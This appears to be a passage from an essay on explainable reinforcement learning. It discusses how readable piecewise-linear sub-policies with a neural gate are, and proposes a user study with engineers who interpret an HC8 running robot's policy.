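A short list of sub-policies should help people answer questions about more than one decision, because the same sub-policies recur, but only if people can learn what each one does. An engineer might be able to learn eight tables of 102 coefficients in a day, particularly with a heatmap that highlights the large values, but probably could not learn sixty-four tables that way.

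Even a task with two features can produce a long list. For crossing a square with a pit in the middle, *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* includes a table of 12 reference points with two equations each, or 94 numbers in total. To find the action at the centre of the square (0.5, 0.5), a reader has to find the nearest reference point, (0.425, 0.568), and evaluate its two equations, which give −0.21 horizontally and −1.33 vertically. The arithmetic is easy, but it's hard to see from the table what route the policy takes around the pit. A drawing of the regions with an arrow in each would probably be much clearer, but drawing is impractical for policies with more than two or three features.

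None of these user studies tested people on a compact piecewise-linear policy with a neural gate. Wabartha and Pineau interpreted their policies themselves. The claim that people understand such policies better than dense ones is plausible but untested.

### What a fair test would ask

A good test could follow the design of the apartment experiments and show the same policy to different groups in different ways. All participants would watch the same HC8 runner and see its sensor readings. One group would see nothing else. A second would also see the coefficients that apply at each step, much as someone analysing a dense policy would. A third would see those coefficients, the number of the current sub-policy, and the full list of eight sub-policies. Comparing the second and third groups would measure what the number and list add to the coefficients.

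Another group could study a dense policy with a similar return, using local coefficients that software has already computed, which would be much fairer than asking people to multiply weight matrices. The results would still depend on both the policy's form and differences in how the two robots run, so this test couldn't replace the comparison within a single policy.

The questions should go beyond calculating one action:

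- Which feature contributed most to the knee's torque at this step? Everyone with coefficients should do well here, whichever policy they have.
- How would the torque change if the hip moved 10% faster? Some of the states should be close to a gate boundary, where the current coefficients give the wrong answer.
- Which way will the knee motor push in a new state? This requires some understanding of when each sub-policy applies.
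- Is anything wrong? The experimenters could reverse the sign of one coefficient or feed the policy a faulty sensor reading.

The experimenters could get the answers to the second and third questions by running the policy, and they would already know the others. They should record accuracy and time as well as ratings, and ask participants how confident they are in each answer, since confident mistakes are the most dangerous. They could also have half the participants judge the robot's behaviour before seeing any coefficients, because that order removed the harm that transparency caused in the apartment experiments.

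The participants should include engineers, with the calculator and plotting tools they would have at work. The study should also have more participants than the earlier policy studies by Silva and colleagues and Paleja and colleagues. By a standard calculation, detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups with 80% probability takes about 64 people in each group.

Results for each kind of question would be more informative than an overall score. If people with the full list could explain individual torques but couldn't predict what the robot would do in a new state, the gate would be the obstacle, and replacing it with a readable tree would be worth some loss of return. If they couldn't explain individual torques either, the linear functions would need fewer features.
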